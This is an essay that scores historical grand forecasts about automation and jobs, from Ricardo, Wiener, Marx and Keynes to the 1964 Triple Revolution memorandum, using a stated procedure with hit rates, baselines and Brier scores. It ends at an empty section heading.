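# How past grand forecasts about automation fared, and what that implies for AI forecasts

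## What the forecasts claimed and how to score one

For about two centuries, economists, scientists and journalists have forecast what machines would do to work. In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that machinery was a general good and wrote that it may "render the population redundant". In 1935, during the Great Depression, the American labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than industry could take them back, until age and death removed the surplus. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) quote both men in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) warned that automatic factories would cause unemployment so severe that the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke".

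These three are grand forecasts, meaning predictions about a whole economy or society over a decade or more, usually derived from one broad theory. All three concern automation, the use of machines for tasks that people did before. Mechanization is the older word, for physical tasks. All three also predict what John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment, which arises when industry saves labour faster than it finds new uses for labour.

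It is hard to settle whether these forecasts came true. Ricardo gave no date, and Clague gave none beyond the lifetimes of the older workers he had in mind. Wiener gave one, but it is easy to miss because it appears two pages before his warning.

### Three kinds of claim

A statement about machines and work can make three kinds of claims. A capability claim is about what machines can do, an adoption claim is about how widely people use them and by when, and an employment claim is about what then happens to jobs. Grand forecasts often don't separate them.

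*The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) cites Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's widely circulated estimate that up to 47 per cent of US jobs were potentially automatable. The estimate covers only what machines could do, not when firms will find them worth buying or what will happen to the workers if they do. A reader who takes it to mean that 47 per cent of workers will lose their jobs is adding forecasts about both.

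Cost can keep a technology from being adopted even when it works, as Wiener saw. He could imagine automatic control at a wholesale grocer or a car maker, but not in a corner grocery or garage, which were too small to bear the expense. He also exempted trades whose work varied so much that nearly every job would need a new program (a "taping", in his word).

The step from adoption to employment is longer. A machine usually takes over one task, but an occupation consists of many, so a worker may lose the task and keep the job. New machines also create jobs. Mokyr and colleagues point to the mechanics, supervisors and accountants whom the early factories hired, and to entirely new sectors, which economists of the time essentially missed. The children of ruined handloom weavers could become telegraph operators, for example. Finally, a cheaper product may sell in larger quantities, and simple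 arithmetic shows how much this can change employment.

### Why the same machine can add jobs or cut them

Suppose a cloth mill has 100 workers who each weave 10 yards a day, 1,000 yards in all. New looms double each worker's output to 20 yards, and competition forces the mill to pass the whole saving on to buyers, so the price halves. The effect on jobs depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

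Suppose the elasticity is 1.5. Halving the price is equivalent to making many one-per-cent cuts in a row. Each cut raises sales by about 1.5 per cent, and these increases compound, so sales rise by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. The mill now sells 2,830 yards a day and, at 20 yards per worker, needs 141 workers, about 41 per cent more than before. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by a factor of only 1.41, to 1,410 yards, and the mill needs 71 workers, about 29 per cent fewer than before. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the mill still needs 100 workers. In general, if productivity rises by a factor *g* and the price falls by the same factor, employment changes by a factor of *g* to the power (elasticity − 1).

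The looms are the same in every case, so a forecaster could correctly predict what they could do and how widely they would be adopted, and still be wrong about whether jobs would grow or shrink.

Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of data on US textiles, steel and cars and found that automation at first raised employment because demand was highly elastic. Once buyers had most of what they wanted, lower prices brought in few extra sales, and further gains in productivity cut jobs. According to Bessen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, these industries spent more decades gaining workers than losing them, despite rapid productivity growth throughout. Even so, employment of production workers at US mills weaving broad cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

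Job losses in one industry don't show that the whole economy lost jobs, since weavers can find other work. Schneider and Vipond note that over two hundred years more jobs have appeared than disappeared, though some displaced workers became unemployed or saw their skills lose value.

### The scoring procedure

Scoring a forecast takes six steps, and the order matters.

1. Find the original wording and its date. Later quotations drop conditions and shift years.
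2. Name the kind of claim: capability, adoption or employment. A passage that makes several claims gets several scores.
3. Fix the horizon, which is the time between making the forecast and the date it speaks about, and the threshold, which is the measured value at which the claim counts as true.
4. Note the stated confidence, as a probability if the forecaster gave one and in the original words if not.
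5. Choose a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "nothing changes".
6. Score the claim as true, false or unscorable, and compare it with the baseline.

The third step has to come before anyone looks up the outcome, because a scorer who already knows it can easily pick a threshold that gives the verdict they want.

There are three main measures for scoring forecasts. The hit rate is the share of a forecaster's checkable predictions that came true. Calibration is how closely the forecaster's stated confidence matches the share that came true. For example, about 70 per cent of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 per cent likely will happen. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

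Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same ten events, six of which then happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all ten | 60% | 0.33 |
| B | 60% for all ten | 60% | 0.24 |
| C | 80% for five events (four happen), 40% for the other five (two happen) | 60% | 0.20 |

For A, each of the six events that happened adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the four that did not adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30, or 0.33 per prediction. That is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering "50 per cent" to everything, entirely because A is overconfident. B is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one event from another. C is equally well calibrated and can partly separate likely events from unlikely ones, which improves its Brier score but not its hit rate.

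These numbers mean little without a baseline. Someone who predicted every year from 1948 to 2011 that US unemployment would average less than 10 per cent would have been right all 64 times, according to the annual table in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012). Anyone who checked whether last year's rate was under 10 per cent and predicted the same again would have done equally well, so the perfect hit rate shows no forecasting skill.

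Most old forecasts can only be marked true, false or unscorable and compared with a baseline. Brier scores require probabilities, which the grand forecasters rarely gave. Measuring calibration requires many predictions from the same person, because a single failed forecast made with 90 per cent confidence may be the one in ten expected to fail.

### Wiener's warning, step by step

Wiener's case shows the procedure at work, since he was more specific than most and people still disagree about whether he was wrong.

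Wiener's warning predates the reorganised second edition of 1954, the version people usually read today. The *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* of 18 August 1950, which the blog Afflictor reprints, carried both the time estimate and the "pleasant joke" a few days before the first edition came out.

The passage contains all three kinds of claim. On capability, Wiener held that a computer could run a factory, taking readings from photocells and thermometers and controlling motors and clutches. He thought an adequate machine, built in moderate numbers, would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars, and that such machines could in time take over "all labor performing judgments of a low level", in offices as well as factories. On adoption, he gave a "rough estimate" that the new tools would need ten to twenty years to come into their own. On employment, he based his prediction of mass unemployment on a single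 analogy, that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave and anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions.

The book applies its horizon of ten to twenty years to the tools and gives no date for the depression. But the year before, Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, had told the head of the car workers' union that a critical situation was "bound to arise under any condition in some ten to twenty years". Together, the two sources suggest a window of roughly 1960 to 1970. Wiener added that a war with a major power like Russia would bring the automatic age within five years. No war with Russia came. Counting the Korean War instead would shorten the horizon and make the forecast less accurate, since US unemployment fell to 2.9 per cent in 1953.

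The threshold has to come from the Depression, because Wiener compared his forecast to it. Lebergott (1957), in *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954*, put the unemployment rate at 24.9 per cent in 1933, the worst year, and at no less than 14.3 per cent in any year from 1931 to 1940. Unemployment that makes the Depression look like a joke should exceed 24.9 per cent, though a generous scorer might use 14.3 per cent as the threshold.

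Those figures are disputed. The Richmond Fed notes that the data come from sparse records and that the swings may have been milder than most people believe. Darby, in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, objected that the standard series counts people on federal work-relief programmes as unemployed, and that correcting this lowers the rates for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 points. With the largest correction, the rate in the mildest Depression year falls to about 7 per cent, which is the most lenient defensible threshold.

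Wiener called the unemployment "perfectly clear" but said he was no expert on the dates. The natural baseline is that unemployment would keep averaging about 5.0 per cent, as it did from 1948 to 1950.

The highest annual unemployment rate between 1960 and 1970 was 6.7 per cent, in 1961, and the average for the eleven years was 4.8 per cent. The employment claim is therefore false under the strict, generous and corrected thresholds, while the simple baseline missed by 0.2 percentage points. If "perfectly clear" means 95 per cent, the claim's Brier score is 0.90. Someone in 1950 who reasoned that one such slump in fifty years implies about a one-in-three chance of one in any twenty-year period would have scored 0.11.

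The claim still fails over a longer window. In *Historical Unemployment Rates in the United States Since 1948*, which runs to December 2025, the worst full year is still 1982, at 9.7 per cent. The monthly rate did reach 14.7 per cent in April 2020, as the statistics commissioner reported in *Statement of William W. Beach* (Beach, 2020), and Lambert (2020), in *20.5 million lose their jobs in April*, called it the highest since 1940. That would pass the generous threshold if a single month counted, but the cause was a pandemic, so a forecast about machines should get no credit for it. The rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

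Wiener's other two claims need to be scored separately. The adoption claim in the book is nearly impossible to score because "come into their own" has no threshold, and opinions differ. Language Log's post *AI panics* (2016) treats the estimate as a radical underestimate of the time needed. A commenter there replies that General Motors put its first robot on an assembly line in 1961 and that Fiat was advertising a car "built by robots" by the end of the 1970s. The letter to Reuther is easier to score because it gives the car assembly line as an example of the coming "factory without employees". No car assembly line was running without employees by 1970.

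Wiener's forecast first went wrong in its claim about what machines could do. He thought the problem of giving machines sense organs was already solved, but Language Log argues that he badly underestimated the difficulty of pattern recognition, of controlling complex mechanisms, and of combining the two. The depression he predicted did not come, but neither did the machines that were supposed to cause it, at least not on his schedule. The record therefore refutes his dated forecast but does not fully test the slave-labour argument.

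### How scoring goes wrong

Several people have scored Wiener before, and their disagreements show where the procedure fails. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a blog post from a research project on AI forecasting, compared unemployment in 1950 with later decades and judged the prediction naive. Commenters objected that Wiener was describing what would follow once machines could do the work of an average mind, which had not yet happened. One commenter could not find where Wiener gave a time scale, but he gives one on page 160 of the 1954 edition.

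A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met, and Wiener did attach conditions. The *Eagle* tied the depression to misuse of the machines, and in his letter he predicted disaster "in the hands of the present industrial set-up". He was a little more hopeful in the second edition, after meeting managers who seemed aware of the danger. But American industry stayed in much the same hands through the 1960s, and in his letter he expected a crisis with or without a war, so it seems fair to hold him to the forecast. His five-year estimate applied only in the case of war with Russia, so it should go unscored.

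Vague wording does more damage, because it can keep a forecast from ever being proved wrong. Sixty-five years after Wiener's book, a writer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) acknowledged that many people still thought its warning overblown, but argued that the trend was turning Wiener's way. Because the warning had no deadline, nobody can ever prove him wrong. Even a forecast with a number can be vague. TIME's *Come the Revolution* reported a forecast from a man named Gulick that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years. Nobody can score it without deciding whether "replace" counts everyone who loses a task to a machine or only those who end up without work.

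Sources can also misdate a forecast. Bailey's *Were the Luddites right?* places Wiener's letter to Reuther in 1948, but the letter is dated 13 August 1949. A one-year error hardly matters for a twenty-year forecast, but it would matter a good deal for Wiener's view that a war could bring large-scale unemployment within two years.

Hindsight can bias a score less visibly, through the choice of measure. One commenter on the blog post proposed replacing the unemployment rate with the share of men who are in the labour force, which had fallen from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70. The proposal has merit, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the latest fall in the US rate to workers leaving the labour force. But the commenter proposed the new measure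 after the unemployment rate had counted against Wiener's forecast, and longer schooling, longer retirements and the entry of women into paid work also lowered the male figure. Scorers can use a second measure if they name it in advance.

Forecasters are no better than their critics at judging whether a forecast has come true. Some fifteen years after his first book on cybernetics, Wiener wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". The US unemployment rate was 5.7 per cent in 1963, slightly below the 5.9 per cent of 1949, the year he wrote to Reuther.

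The last problem is that people tend to score the dramatic errors, which are more fun to quote. The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964, which warned of mass joblessness from computers, has become a standard example. People tend to forget the dull successes. Mokyr and colleagues recall that the economist David Wells found little evidence in 1889 that machinery had hurt labour, and that Arthur Hadley pointed out in 1896 that employment had grown most where machines had improved most. In 1939, four years after Clague's gloomy article, Edna Lonigan of the US Department of Labor wrote that "our present unemployment has little to do with machines". Her view has held up far better than Clague's.

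Selecting which forecasts to include can greatly distort the hit rate. Suppose the forecasters of some decade made 100 predictions and got 70 right. If a collection of amusing mistakes includes 20 of the 30 failures and 2 of the successes, its hit rate is 9 per cent. A collection of successful forecasts would be just as misleading in the other direction, and scoring each entry carefully would not correct either one. An accurate hit rate requires a complete set, either everything one person predicted in a given book or a series that an institution publishes on a schedule however the last round turned out, as the US government does with its occupational projections.

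## Scoring the theories of Ricardo, Marx and Keynes

Three of the most quoted grand forecasts came from theories of the whole economy. David Ricardo argued in 1821 that machinery could leave part of the population without work. Karl Marx argued in 1867 that workers' lot would worsen as capital grew. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1930 that within a century people might be rich enough to work only fifteen hours a week. Each theory consists of several claims that fared very differently, although each man is usually given a single verdict.

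### Ricardo and the fund for wages

For years Ricardo thought that workers who lost their jobs to machines would find others. In his example, machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but buyers want only twice as many, so some stocking makers lose their jobs. The capital that paid them still exists, and its owner, wanting a return, will hire people to make something else.

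Ricardo took this back in a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. His new argument depends on how the capitalist pays for the machine. He imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is invested in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10 per cent on the whole capital.

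One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of food and necessaries. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit still £2,000. But once he has taken the profit, he has £5,500 for next year's wages, so he can employ 42 per cent as many workers as before. With the machine's help, they need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace their own wages and yield his £2,000, so he has no reason to go back to the old method. The net produce, from which profits and rents come, has not fallen, but the gross produce has halved, and Ricardo held that the gross produce determines how many people a country can employ.

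Historians disagree about what changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. Piero Sraffa, who edited his works, traces a change in his reasoning in *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* (1951). By Sraffa's account, Ricardo was still telling the economist John McCulloch in 1820 that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour". That autumn, in notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, he wrote that capital turned into machinery would create little extra demand for workers. He had apparently not fully changed his view by 29 November, but by the following March Malthus was telling others that he had. McCulloch, whom Ricardo had only just converted to the old view, protested bitterly. Ricardo replied that his new conclusions were "as demonstrable as any of the truths of geometry".

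Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think that events persuaded Ricardo. He had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, so argument alone had not been enough. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined its committee on the Poor Laws, just as the protests of handloom weavers reached their height. Nobody has found the moment that changed his mind, and his chapter uses only hypothetical numbers. What persuaded him matters for the score, because if he had the weavers in mind, their ruin cannot count as something he predicted.

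Ricardo also attached conditions that people seldom quote. His example assumes a sudden invention that the capitalist pays for out of the wage fund, but he conceded that real inventions come gradually and new savings mostly pay for them. Cheaper goods would help capitalists save more, and they would in time use those savings to hire people again. If the machine raised output enough to keep the gross produce from falling, every class would gain. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

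Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out the other assumptions behind Ricardo's numerical example. In their reconstruction, the economy does not grow, everyone consumes only corn, and the new machine is useful only on land better than the worst in cultivation. If landlords instead spend their rents on goods that workers make by hand, total employment rises once the machine yields at least 8,250 units of corn a year beyond what it needs to break even. Freni and Salvadori see the strong assumptions as a way to isolate the job losses and don't think they make such losses rare. Still, the example proves only that machinery can reduce employment.

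### How Ricardo's claims fared

Ricardo was right that machinery can badly hurt a class of workers, and the handloom weavers are the usual proof. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while pay in the cotton factories stayed at about 120. But the dates only partly fit his theory. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against some 240,000 handloom weavers, whose numbers were still rising. Much of the early fall probably came from people crowding into a trade that anyone could learn quickly and practise at home. The historian Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, dates the decisive effect of the power loom to after 1820. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

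Ricardo's warning that the population as a whole would become redundant depended on a fall in gross produce, which did not happen. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that British output grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1770 to 1800, 1.6 per cent from 1800 to 1830 and 2.3 per cent from 1830 to 1860. The warning therefore cannot be scored as a conditional forecast. If it is quoted without the condition, it is false, because mass unemployment did not follow.

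Ricardo made a better forecast that almost nobody quotes. He wrote that demand for labour would keep growing as capital grew, but more slowly than capital. In Crafts's growth figures, the labour force grew more slowly than the capital stock in all three periods, by 1.3 against 2.9 per cent a year in the last. If "demand for labour" means the whole wage bill instead of the number of workers, the claim holds from 1770 to 1800 and from 1830 to 1860 but fails in between. A baseline in which labour and capital grow at the same rate does worse on both measures.

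The worst part of Ricardo's system was an older idea, shared with Malthus, that any rise in wages would make the population grow until wages sank back to subsistence. Crafts estimates that if population growth had still affected wages as it did before the industrial revolution, the growth of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. Instead, they rose by about 12 per cent.

### Marx and the worsening lot

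Marx also expected machinery to hold wages down, but he blamed the way capital grows rather than the birth rate. *Capital* (Marx, 1867) divides capital into a constant part, which buys machines and materials, and a variable part, which pays wages. If both grow at the same rate, demand for workers grows too and wages may rise. But competition pushes firms to mechanize, so the variable part shrinks as a share of the whole.

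Workers lose jobs if the share of capital spent on wages falls faster than total capital grows. Suppose a firm spends £100, half of it on wages. If its capital doubles to £200 while the wage share drops to a fifth, it pays £40 in wages and has to let people go. If its capital triples with the same wage share, it pays £60 and can hire. Marx believed that accumulation itself speeds up mechanization, so that the system keeps producing more workers than it needs. As Blake puts it in *An American Looks at Karl Marx*, the working population makes itself "relatively superfluous" by creating new capital. Marx called the surplus the industrial reserve army. Its members compete for jobs, which holds down the pay of those in work, and employers can draw on them during booms.

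From this Marx concluded that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse". Readers have argued ever since over what "worse" means. On the absolute reading, workers get poorer. Deville's 1893 abridgement, *The People's Marx*, leans towards this reading, calling pauperism the inevitable consequence of capitalism. On the relative reading, workers may live better while their share of what they produce shrinks. The words "high or low" fit the relative reading better, or a broader one in which the lot includes long hours, discipline and insecurity as well as pay. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) attributes an intermediate view to Marx, that real wages would stay constant while output per worker surged.

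British wages did lag behind output per worker in the decades before Marx wrote. Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described it in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Crafts recalculated the early period's figures using newer estimates of national output. All figures in this table are growth in per cent a year.

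| Period | Output per worker (Allen) | Real wage (Allen) | Output per worker (Crafts) | Real wage (Crafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 (Crafts: from 1770) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | – | – |

Allen and Crafts both find a lag from 1800 to 1830, but Crafts's is much smaller. They also disagree about labour's share of national income between 1800 and 1860. Allen estimates that it fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while Crafts estimates that it rose from 56 to 60 per cent.

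The gap comes mostly from the choice of price index. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, which is right for judging how well workers lived. Crafts argues that labour's share should be calculated using the prices of what the country produced, because it compares employers' wage bills with the value of their output. Because the prices of British manufactures, especially cotton goods, were falling fast, wages rose more relative to the prices of what employers sold than to the prices of what workers bought. On Crafts's figures, the share of profits did rise, from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landlords. Other researchers' wage series show larger gains than Allen's for 1780 to 1840, of 35 and 46.5 per cent, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

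All of this happened before *Capital* appeared, so even a perfect match with the decades of lagging wages would make the theory a good description, not an accurate forecast. The forecast starts in 1867. Both the absolute reading and the constant-wage version are false, because real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year for forty years, a total rise of 89 per cent. Extending the 1830–1860 growth rate would have given a rise of 41 per cent by 1900, which is too low but in the right direction. That baseline is a little unfair to Marx, since he did not have Allen's series.

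The relative reading of Marx also did badly at first, because wages grew faster than output per worker from 1860 to 1900. It has done better lately, since labour's share of income has shrunk in most advanced economies since the 1990s, as Friedman notes in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). But Marx gave no date, so it can't be scored.

The broad reading is the hardest to test because there is no agreed measure of workers' lot. Acemoglu and Johnson, following the historian E. P. Thompson, stress that weavers who had set their own hours at home lost that freedom in the factories, a loss that wage data don't show. They also describe how conditions improved after about 1850, as new kinds of work appeared and workers gained votes and unions. That improvement counts against the claim that workers' lot "must" grow worse.

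Capitalist economies have always had some unemployed people, and Marx was right that this "reserve army" weakens other workers' bargaining position. The evidence does not show that it has grown. The US unemployment rate was lower in late 2026 than its average for 1948 to 1950, though that rate leaves out people who want more hours or have stopped looking for work.

### Keynes's growth forecast

Keynes (1930) wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as Britain was sliding into the Depression and many people thought the great age of progress was over. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high.

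Keynes reasoned from compound interest. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year increases by half in twenty years and multiplies about 7.2 times in a hundred (Keynes wrote seven and a half). He also thought that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year, which on its own multiplies output by 2.7 in a century. He did not say how he combined the two. The usual modern method gives capital a weight of about a third, so capital per head growing at 2 per cent a year adds roughly 0.67 points to the 1 per cent from better technique. Growth of 1.67 per cent a year makes people 5.2 times as rich after a century, which is within his range of four to eight times. The ends of that range require growth of 1.4 and 2.1 per cent a year.

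The forecast came true early in Britain. In a second paper, *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) puts UK output per head in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, so the forecast would have held even if growth had stopped there. US output per head was on course to exceed nine times its 1929 level by 2029 until the financial crisis, and Friedman found it still on course for eight times that level afterwards. Simple baselines do much worse. Assuming no change misses the rise entirely, and extending the growth in British output per worker from 1860 to 1900 gives only a 2.8-fold rise. Keynes is one of the few grand forecasters to have beaten the trend.

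The score could change depending on what Keynes meant by "the standard of life", which he did not define. The average can rise while the median family gains little. Friedman calculates that if US median family income grew for a full century at its average rate from 1947 to 2012, it would rise a little over 3.5 times, just short of Keynes's lower limit. The forecast is therefore true of average output in both countries but narrowly false of the typical American family.

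### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes's prediction that wealth would bring leisure rested on a claim about needs. He divided them into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and prefer to spend their energies on other things. He expected most people to still want some work, so society could share out the work that remained, and "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" might be enough for a long time.

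Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week was more tentative than the popular version. He offered fifteen hours as a way to ration work that nobody would strictly need, and he said "may". He also made his conclusion conditional on no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War broke the first condition, but the growth he forecast came anyway, so the war doesn't explain why his forecast for hours failed. Friedman makes a small error when he includes in the hours forecast Keynes's remark that "a quarter of the human effort" might suffice. That remark was about farming, mining and manufacturing within Keynes's own lifetime.

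Working hours fell until about 1970 and then levelled off. Friedman's figures for full-time American workers show a week of 69 hours in 1830 and 47 in 1930, and the average week was just under 39 hours by 1970. It was 39.2 hours in 2007 and 38.5 in 2012, the same as in 1980. Friedman is generous in calling Keynes's fifteen-hour forecast roughly consistent with the previous hundred years, as a comparison with simple rules that anyone could have applied in 1930 shows.

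| Rule applied in 1930 | Weekly hours in 2030 | Gap from the 38.5 hours of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes's fifteen-hour week | 15 | 23.5 |
| Nothing changes | 47 | 8.5 |
| Hours fall by 22 again, as in 1830–1930 | 25 | 13.5 |
| Hours fall by the same proportion again | 32 | 6.5 |

Keynes predicted too large a fall in working hours, and his forecast did worse than every baseline. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made the same mistake in the 1960s. Keynes's date of 2030 is still a few years off, but nobody seriously expects the working week to halve by then.

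### Testing the explanations for the miss

Friedman's main explanation is inequality. US median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then to 2012, so the typical family never received the income that was supposed to let it work less. The best evidence for this account is that income growth slowed and working hours stopped falling at about the same time, in the early 1970s.

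Inequality, however, can explain at most about half of the gap between 39 hours and 15. The week shortened by eight hours from 1930 to 1970, and at that pace Americans would still be working about 27 hours in 2030. British evidence is even harder to reconcile with the inequality explanation. Crafts reports time-use diaries showing that highly educated men, who usually earn the most, did more paid work in 2014 than in 1974 (332 minutes a day against 320), while men with little education did less (318 against 356). If low incomes kept people at work, the better-off should have cut their hours the most.

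New wants may also help explain why working hours stopped falling. Friedman points out that a luxury can become a necessity once everyone else has it. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and living without one now cuts a person off. People also get used to a higher standard of living and compare themselves with others. This is all plausible, and it supports Keynes's worry about relative needs more than his hope about absolute ones. But hours kept falling for decades while people acquired telephones and cars, so new wants can explain the stall only together with something that changed around 1970. The same objection applies to the idea that hours stopped falling because work became more pleasant as people left farms and factories for offices, since that shift was well under way before the stall.

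Economists usually analyse this question in terms of income and substitution effects. A rise in pay lets people afford more time off (the income effect), but it also raises the pay they give up for each hour off (the substitution effect). Keynes in effect assumed that the income effect would far outweigh the substitution effect. If income rises eightfold while the week shrinks from 48 hours to 15, hours fall by about 0.56 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. British men's working year shrank from 2,500 hours in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011, on Crafts's figures, while output per head rose by a factor of 5.15. That is a fall of about 0.19 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output per head, a third of what the forecast needed. The substitution effect also fits the diaries of the highly educated, who now give up more pay for each hour off. Still, the two terms only name the sides of a choice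 and don't explain why people chose as they did.

Britain also gives reason to doubt that the stall in working hours is general. British men's annual hours fell by 14 per cent between 1931 and 1971 and by another 15 per cent between 1971 and 2011. Part of the difference from America comes from how hours are measured. Weekly figures can miss holidays, and British men's holidays grew from 2.2 weeks a year in 1931 to 5.8 in 2011.

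Crafts also counts free time over a whole life, allowing 5,844 waking hours a year. A man aged 20 in 1931 could expect to live another 47.1 years, about 4.7 of them in retirement. Working 2,500 hours a year for the other 42.4 years would leave him 169,152 hours for leisure and unpaid work at home. A man aged 20 in 2011 could expect another 59.4 years, including 16.4 in retirement, and 267,959 free hours. That is 58 per cent more, and over two-thirds of the increase comes in retirement. Crafts calculates that a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the gains in life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw would have produced a rise of 53 per cent, so the actual rise exceeded the lifetime version of Keynes's forecast.

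This is a serious reply, but Keynes's forecast should still count as a miss. Keynes said nothing about lifetimes, and Crafts chose the new measure long after the old one had failed. Most of the increase in retirement comes from men living longer, which Keynes did not predict. The result also depends on counting unpaid work as free time. Men's housework and other unpaid work rose steeply as married women took jobs, and leisure alone grew by 42 per cent, against 56.5 per cent in the Keynes-style benchmark. The 42 per cent figure itself depends on a guess about how much unpaid work men did at home in 1931, and other guesses give 37 to 48 per cent.

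Crafts is more convincing on why the working week stayed long. A 65-year-old man could expect to live 11.4 more years in 1931 and 18.3 more in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings to maintain the same standard of living. Saving for a longer retirement gave people a reason to keep working in their forties, which helps to explain why prosperous men did not cut their hours. This suggests that Keynes was partly right that people would want more leisure, but wrong about when they would take it.

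Keynes also claimed that technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Post-war unemployment rates support him, though he gave no date for the end of the phase. He assumed that people would share out the remaining work and that wages would stay high. The British economist James Meade doubted this in 1965. Friedman describes Meade's alternative, in which automated industries need few workers, wages sink, and most people end up serving the owners of the machines. Friedman thought in 2015 that this was the likelier future. The real hourly pay of ordinary American workers, which was 5 per cent lower in 2013 than in 1973, fits that view. Unemployment rates can't show whether Keynes or Meade was right, because Meade expected people to have worse jobs, not to be out of work.

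## Scoring the predictions of mass unemployment from computers, 1950 to 1995

Keynes had called technological unemployment a passing phase, but in March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists told President Lyndon Johnson that it had become permanent. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, blamed "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. Their memorandum is the best known in a series of forecasts, from Norbert Wiener's in 1950 to Jeremy Rifkin's in 1995, that computers would leave much of the population without work.

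### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The committee argued from two observations. Output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average, and unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade so far. The members inferred that machines were improving too fast for many workers to keep up. They reasoned that, since most people need wages to buy goods, an economy that needs less and less labour will produce goods that the jobless cannot afford. They concluded that society should give everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right", with or without a job.

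That conclusion is a proposal, so only the forecasts behind it can be scored as true or false. The committee refused to commit to a pace, but ten years is a generous horizon for scoring them, because the committee wrote that joblessness and inadequate incomes "confront us now".

| Claim in 1964 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth will speed up further | It slowed in the late 1960s, and from 1973 to 1995 it ran at about 1.5% a year, roughly half the post-war rate | False |
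| Measures to raise demand cannot restore full employment | Unemployment averaged 4.6% from 1964 to 1973 and fell to 3.5% in 1969 | False |
| Private industry will create no significant number of jobs, if cybernation spreads through services | Private payrolls grew by about 9.5 million from 1964 to 1969 | False, or unscorable if the condition failed |
| Black unemployment will not drop substantially | The rate for nonwhite workers fell from 9.8% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, then rose to 13.8% in 1975 | False at five years, true at eleven |

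A forecast that unemployment would stay at its 1963 rate of 5.7 per cent would have been about 1.1 points too high on average. The committee expected unemployment to rise, so its forecast was even less accurate.

The weakest part of the committee's reasoning was the evidence for a break in the trend. Three years of growth at just over 3.5 per cent, during a recovery from recession, was only slightly above the post-war trend of about 3.2 per cent in the private economy, but the committee called 1960 the first visible upsurge of a new era.

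### Drucker, Diebold and the calmer view

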